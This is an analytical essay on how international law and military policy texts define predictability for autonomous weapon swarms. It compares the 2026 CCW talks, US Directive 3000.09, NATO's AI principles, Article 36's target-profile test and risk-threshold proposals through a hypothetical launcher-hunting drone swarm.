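- The draft wants states to ensure that a system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without a human. If drone 17 takes over another drone's part of the valley, its own search area has changed, but the swarm's hasn't.
- Someone must be able to deactivate the system in time. An operator who can recall most of the drones may have control of most of the systems, or she may have failed to deactivate the only one.

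A government could easily pick whichever reading suits its weapon. The draft would protect civilians better if it explicitly required states to show compliance at both levels, by estimating the swarm's total effects and limiting what any one drone can strike.

### Predictable operation or predictable effects?

In August 2026 the group's chair proposed that states ensure that the operation and effects of these systems are predictable. The proposal also covered reliability, traceability and explainability. He had removed the word "adequate", which some delegations found ambiguous, and said earlier drafts had not made clear that effects had to be predictable as well as operation. This addition could have been decisive for the launcher swarm, because its total effect is fairly predictable but its operation isn't, if "operation" means where each drone goes and what it does.

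In the United Nations transcript of that session, Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of the proposal. The delegate argued that people can judge whether an attack will be lawful only if they can anticipate the system's behaviour, and that this judgement is meaningful only if the system consistently behaves as they expect. Investigating a strike and holding someone accountable for it also require a way to trace and explain what happened.

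This argument is convincing about investigations but less so about prediction, because the commander can sometimes anticipate the effects without anticipating the behaviour that produces them. She hardly needs to know which drone goes where if the valley contains only launchers and bare rock, but she may need to know much more if it contains a village. The proposal would have required predictable operation in both cases.

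Russia objected that nobody had explained what the terms meant or how to apply them. The United Arab Emirates supported an appropriate level of predictability but noted that the group had no agreed definition. Turkey said that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard" for learning systems and wanted the word "adequately" restored. According to another United Nations transcript, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom also asked for a qualifier such as "sufficiently". Ukraine, which was fighting a war in which drones were widely used, called the requirement "ordinary common sense", saying that any responsible user wants a reliable and predictable weapon.

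Adding a qualifier would have made the requirement achievable but left Russia's question about meaning unanswered, because "sufficiently predictable" could still refer to the path of one drone, the number of launchers destroyed or the chance of hitting a civilian.

The states adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. The final version dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reported that the group had not yet published the document. The chair later told states that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated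 effects of these weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

After the deletion, people must still anticipate a system's effects, but the text no longer explicitly requires the system to operate predictably. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues that understanding a system's effects depends on predictability and explainability. If so, a state that takes the remaining requirement seriously will, in practice, have to meet some of the deleted requirements too.

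### Which tank, or any tank

Shortly before the report's adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the phrase "specific group of targets" in its description of autonomous weapons. The phrase means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. According to the United Nations transcript, it doesn't include a class of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses from a class falls within the group's description of an autonomous weapon. This seems to imply that a weapon restricted to a formation that people have picked may fall outside the description.

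A commander could order forty drones to attack the eight tanks now parked beside the bridge, or to attack any tanks in the valley. Under either order, nobody knows which drone will hit which tank. But under the first she knows which tanks the drones are supposed to hit, while under the second she learns which tanks they chose only afterwards. On the chair's reading, uncertainty about the target matters much more than uncertainty about which drone will hit it.

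But the chair also said that the description covers whatever a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its purpose. Drones that could attack any tank but have orders to attack those eight may therefore still count as autonomous weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The conference works by consensus. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed committing to binding rules, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

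The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Until the new process produces a treaty, the CCW has no binding rule requiring anyone to predict what an autonomous weapon will do, beyond what humanitarian law already requires.

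### The case for judgement over control

Several states prefer to emphasise human judgement, and their reasons have merit. Israel's delegate objected to "human judgment and control" as a single concept because readers could take it to mean continuous supervision. The delegate argued that people also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its limits, plan a mission and activate it. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds, leaving no time for a person to intervene. Canada said that context should determine whether people need direct or indirect control, and whether they exercise it before or during an attack. All three statements are in the same United Nations transcript.

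The United States has argued that humanitarian law doesn't itself require human control. The United Kingdom accepted this but replied that control is essential for complying with the law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. At the 2026 talks, the British delegate described control as how armed forces carry out their legal judgements. For example, a commander might judge an attack lawful only if it stays north of a river, and a boundary in the drones' software would carry out that judgement.

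A rule about judgement suits swarms because it can focus on the decisions an operator is able to make well. She would fail if she tried to supervise all forty drones, so a rule that required her to do so would either ban the swarm or encourage her to pretend she was supervising them all.

But judgement still requires prediction. The British delegate's own account rests on Article 57, under which planners weigh expected harm against anticipated advantage. A commander with no idea what her drones might strike can't do that, however experienced she is. Bangladesh's delegate worried that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural", which is a fair concern if "judgement" comes to mean just signing a launch order. The ICRC and New Zealand added that someone has to put the judgement into effect. An operator who can't supervise or recall the drones can't correct for a mistaken forecast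 after launch, so she needs a better forecast than someone who can intervene.

### US Directive 3000.09

The best-known policy built on judgement is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is binding inside the department, but it isn't a treaty or a statute, and the department can rewrite it.

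The directive's main requirement for prediction is in its testing rules. Engineers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon realistically to ensure that it will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

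The launcher swarm could satisfy the limits on time and area without anyone predicting a single drone's route. The phrase "function as anticipated" is more ambiguous. The swarm meets this requirement if the department anticipates nine to twelve launchers destroyed and the trials bear this out, but forty drones that improvise are unlikely to meet it if the department anticipates how each drone will behave. The first reading is more natural for a weapon that people buy and use as a swarm. However, the directive also aims to prevent engagements that the commander didn't intend, and a test that recorded only the number of launchers destroyed could miss one, such as a strike on a bus.

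The requirement about adaptive opponents may be the hardest to meet. A swarm can produce the same total in every trial until an opponent finds a decoy that fools all forty drones. The directive also requires engineers to look for new operating states and test them after the software changes. This is manageable for one drone, but forty drones have so many combinations of states that testers who treat the swarm as the weapon can try only a tiny sample.

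### Article 36 and the conditions that trigger force

Article 36, which campaigns for what it calls meaningful human control, wants users to foresee which external conditions will trigger a system to apply force. In the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Richard Moyes argues that to predict what will happen, a user needs to understand both the system and the place where she will use it. She doesn't need to know every line of code, but she should be able to explain before the attack what those conditions are.

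Those conditions make up the weapon's target profile. A simple mine's profile might be a weight above a certain threshold, and the profile of a drone that homes in on radar might be a signal on certain frequencies. A user can state either profile and then ask what else would meet it, such as a farmer's tractor heavy enough to set off an anti-tank mine.

A neural network trained on photographs of tanks creates a problem for this test. The user can explain that the weapon attacks things that look like tanks, but she may not know which features the network relies on. Moyes thinks this might make such a network an unacceptable basis for a target profile. He objects more firmly to systems that change their target profiles after activation, since no user could have described the new profile beforehand.

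The launcher swarm could therefore fail Article 36's test even if it destroyed exactly eleven launchers on every trial, because the test concerns how conditions in the world lead to a strike, and users learn little about that from the total. A swarm could pass even if its drones take very unpredictable routes, as long as its users can explain precisely what will make a drone strike and can limit where and when that may happen.

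That focus seems sensible, but requiring an explanation may be too strict in some cases and too weak in others. A network that nobody can explain might confuse buses with launchers less often than a simple rule that everyone understands, such as "any vehicle longer than ten metres". A user could explain that rule perfectly and still hit buses. Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 says in the same discussion that users need to know what will fall within the profile, including objects they don't intend to hit. Test results on buses may be more useful for this than an explanation of how the network works.

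### NATO's principles

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These are political commitments, so a member that violates one isn't breaching a treaty.

Two of the principles come close to requiring predictability, which isn't itself on the list. The reliability principle requires developers to define explicit uses for an AI application and test its safety, security and robustness within them. The governability principle requires that people be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The launcher swarm could probably satisfy both if its developers tested it for exactly this job and the operator had a working recall. She would need to notice a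 drone going astray in time to stop it, but wouldn't need to predict that it would be drone 17.

The principles apply to "AI applications", which could mean the recognition software, the drone that carries it or the swarm. Testing the recognition software alone wouldn't show what happens when one drone is fooled and calls in ten others.

The texts compare as follows:

| Text | What people have to foresee | Status | Would the launcher swarm pass? |
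| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additional Protocol I | Expected military advantage and harm to civilians | Binding on the states that joined it | Only with a forecast of civilian harm as well as launchers destroyed |
| ICRC position, 2021 | Effects, which people must "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain | Recommendation | Depends on what counts as an effect and as sufficient |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | "Effects in attack" | Draft, not binding | Probably, if the system is the swarm and its limits hold |
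| Chair's proposal, August 2026 | Operation and effects | Not in the final report | Doubtful, if operation includes each drone's actions |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | That the weapon will "function as anticipated", within a set time and area | Binding inside the US Department of Defense | Possibly, after realistic tests against opponents who adapt |
| Minor and colleagues | Outcomes, and the conditions that trigger force | Proposal | Only if users can explain what the drones treat as a launcher |
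| NATO principles, 2021 | Performance within defined uses | Political commitment | Probably, with suitable tests and a working recall |

### Artillery and ballistic missiles

A defender of swarms can point out that gunners have never known where each shell will land. They know the aim point and the spread around it. A common measure of the spread is the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the aim point that should contain half of the impacts. If the errors follow a normal distribution that is equally wide in every direction, the chance that a shell lands within a distance r is

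1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Suppose forty shells have a CEP of 50 metres. About 20 should land within 50 metres of the aim point, and almost certainly between 10 and 30. On average, between 37 and 38 should land within 100 metres. The chance that at least one lands more than 150 metres away is about 7 or 8 per cent. Nobody can predict where a particular shell will fall, but armies have long accepted forecasts for the whole group, and lawyers don't treat all artillery as indiscriminate. The same goes for a traditional ballistic missile, which mostly coasts after its engine burns out and lands somewhere around an aim point that its user chose.

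A commander may fire forty shells without knowing where each will land. By the same reasoning, a rule shouldn't disqualify a swarm merely because nobody can predict each drone's path.

But the gunner has chosen the aim point, so she can study a map or photograph of the ground within 150 metres of it, about 0.07 square kilometres, and consider what a stray shell might hit. The launcher swarm can strike anywhere in 25 square kilometres, an area some 350 times larger. Its commander doesn't know what her drones will find there, so she is uncertain about both what they will strike and where.

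Drones may also be more likely than shells to harm civilians by mistake. Suppose thirty civilian vehicles are scattered around the valley, and a shell can injure people within 30 metres. A shell that lands at a random point in the valley has about 1 chance in 300 of landing that close to a vehicle. A drone that mistakes something for a missile launcher flies straight at it, and most things in a valley that look like a launcher are vehicles. Nearly every mistaken drone strike could therefore hit a vehicle, possibly with people inside.

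A swarm that rarely misidentifies vehicles could still be much safer for civilians than a barrage. Gunners might need hundreds of shells to destroy twelve scattered launchers, and every shell has to land somewhere, whereas a drone that finds no launcher can fly home. But the commander can't use the gunner's kind of forecast to establish that the swarm is safer. She needs to know what kinds of object are in the valley and how often the drones mistake each kind for a launcher.

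Mines and homing torpedoes fall between shells and swarms, because they also strike whatever triggers them, so their users usually can't name the target in advance. Armed forces have accepted them under restrictions, and one of the CCW's protocols covers mines. This precedent counts against banning every weapon whose user doesn't know the exact target, but it also suggests that such weapons need rules that artillery doesn't.

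Even an excellent forecast of an attack's overall pattern doesn't make the attack acceptable. In 1944 Germany launched V-1 flying bombs at London, and they landed on people's homes. The actuary R. D. Clarke later divided 144 square kilometres of the south of the city, where 537 bombs had landed, into 576 equal squares. If the bombs had fallen at random, about 227 squares should have had no hits, and 229 had none. About 99 should have had exactly two hits, and 93 did. An analyst who knew only the total number of bombs could have forecast this distribution very well without predicting where any of them would land.

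### Thresholds for risk

In 2024 Blanchard and colleagues proposed a way to set a threshold for how predictable a weapon must be. They accept that the ICRC's ban would be hard to implement, because weapons range from almost entirely predictable to almost entirely unpredictable and there is no obvious place to draw the line. They also argue against judging predictability on its own, because a very unpredictable weapon that can do hardly any harm might be acceptable under certain conditions.

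Their method, which they adapted from work on climate risk, considers the source of the danger, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the measures that could reduce the risk. An assessor uses these to estimate how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, then looks up the combination in a matrix. Two rows of their provisional matrix are enough to show how it works:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
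| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |

The result depends heavily on whether the assessor rates a single strike or the whole mission. The swarm that made 100 strike decisions had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong on each one. If a wrongful strike counts as serious, the risk of each decision is "negligible". But if the errors are independent, 87 per cent of missions include at least one wrongful strike, so the risk of the mission is "extreme". A manufacturer who reported the first rating and a critic who reported the second would both be reading the matrix correctly.

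The matrix also obscures the risk of clustered errors. When fog or a decoy gave the errors a correlation of 0.1, only 37 per cent of missions included a wrongful strike, which lowers the rating from "extreme" to "high". If ten or more wrongful strikes in one mission count as major, correlation raises the chance of that outcome from 1 in 29,000 to 1 in 16, but both chances fall in the first column and are rated "low". Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge criticism of such matrices and mention continuous scales as an alternative. Continuous scales seem necessary for swarms, because a 20 per cent chance of ten wrongful strikes is an enormous risk for most purposes.

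A more useful part of the proposal would let an assessor treat an unlikely harm as more likely if the estimate rests on weak knowledge. In the row for serious harm, moving one column to the right changes the rating from "negligible" to "high". A swarm with a good record in one desert could then receive a worse rating for a city than for another desert before anyone had seen it fail.

They would then compare the risk with what a community is willing to accept. One tool is a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

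W = (I × A) / (C × B)

Here I is how seriously using the weapon would interfere with a principle such as protecting civilians, and C is how important it is in this case to satisfy a competing interest such as national security. A and B are the general weights that the community gives to the principle and the interest. A high W favours protecting the principle. If A and B are equal, I = 4 and C = 2 would give W = 2.

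Blanchard and colleagues don't assign real values, because states haven't agreed on any and the numbers could look arbitrary. They want a legitimate forum with many kinds of participants to decide what risk is tolerable, but they recognise that it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community. The people in the valley would probably choose different weights from the government that owns the drones. The formula makes such a disagreement visible but can't resolve it.

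### Can an unexplained process be discriminating?

Humanitarian law requires attackers to discriminate between military targets and civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. He then asks whether good test results are enough, since the system might have reached the right answers through faulty reasoning that could later produce a disastrous mistake.

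Boothby moves quickly between outcomes that nobody can explain and outcomes that nobody can predict. The difference matters because a network that nobody can explain, like the one that recognised trucks, may still be highly predictable. Article 51 is about whether people can direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and it doesn't mention explanation. A lawyer could therefore argue that good tests are enough, as long as the attack takes place in similar conditions.

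An explanation would help with that proviso, as with the network that relied on shadows. If a network recognises launchers by the camouflage nets that usually cover them, a drone using it might attack a market stall under a similar net. Testers who had never photographed such a stall would have no warning of this.

Boothby also asks whether linking several AI systems creates an impenetrable field of "un-explainability". He means systems that each contribute to one combined output, as drones do when they vote on a target. Even if every drone's vote could be explained, those explanations might not account for the result. For example, drone 17 may have voted for a truck because drone 16 did, and drone 16 may have done so because of a shadow. Boothby leaves open whether this makes such a system unlawful. The argument about tests would at least require testing the linked drones together.

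He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They might set thresholds for different uses, and testers would measure each system against the relevant one. He imagines a scale from zero to ten, on which a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten and most uses of force a high score. He admits that humans also make mistakes, but says people can usually identify and learn from them, whereas it may be impossible to find out in time what went wrong inside an AI system.

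A score of this kind would be easier to apply than a demand for complete explanations. It would also be more realistic, because armed forces at war are unlikely to give up a useful weapon just because its software is opaque. But there is no agreed way to measure trustworthiness, and a single score could hide differences that matter for a swarm. For example, it could hide that a swarm of forty drones might earn a nine for finding launchers but a three for avoiding attacks on buses.

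Boothby wants testers to check whether a system reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed. He also notes that a weapons review covers only the intended circumstances of use. A commander may normally assume that a weapon her government issues is lawful within the review's limits. If the reviewers approved the swarm for open country, she can rely on their tests for how often it mistakes a bus for a launcher, but she still has to find out whether any buses are due to drive through the valley that afternoon.
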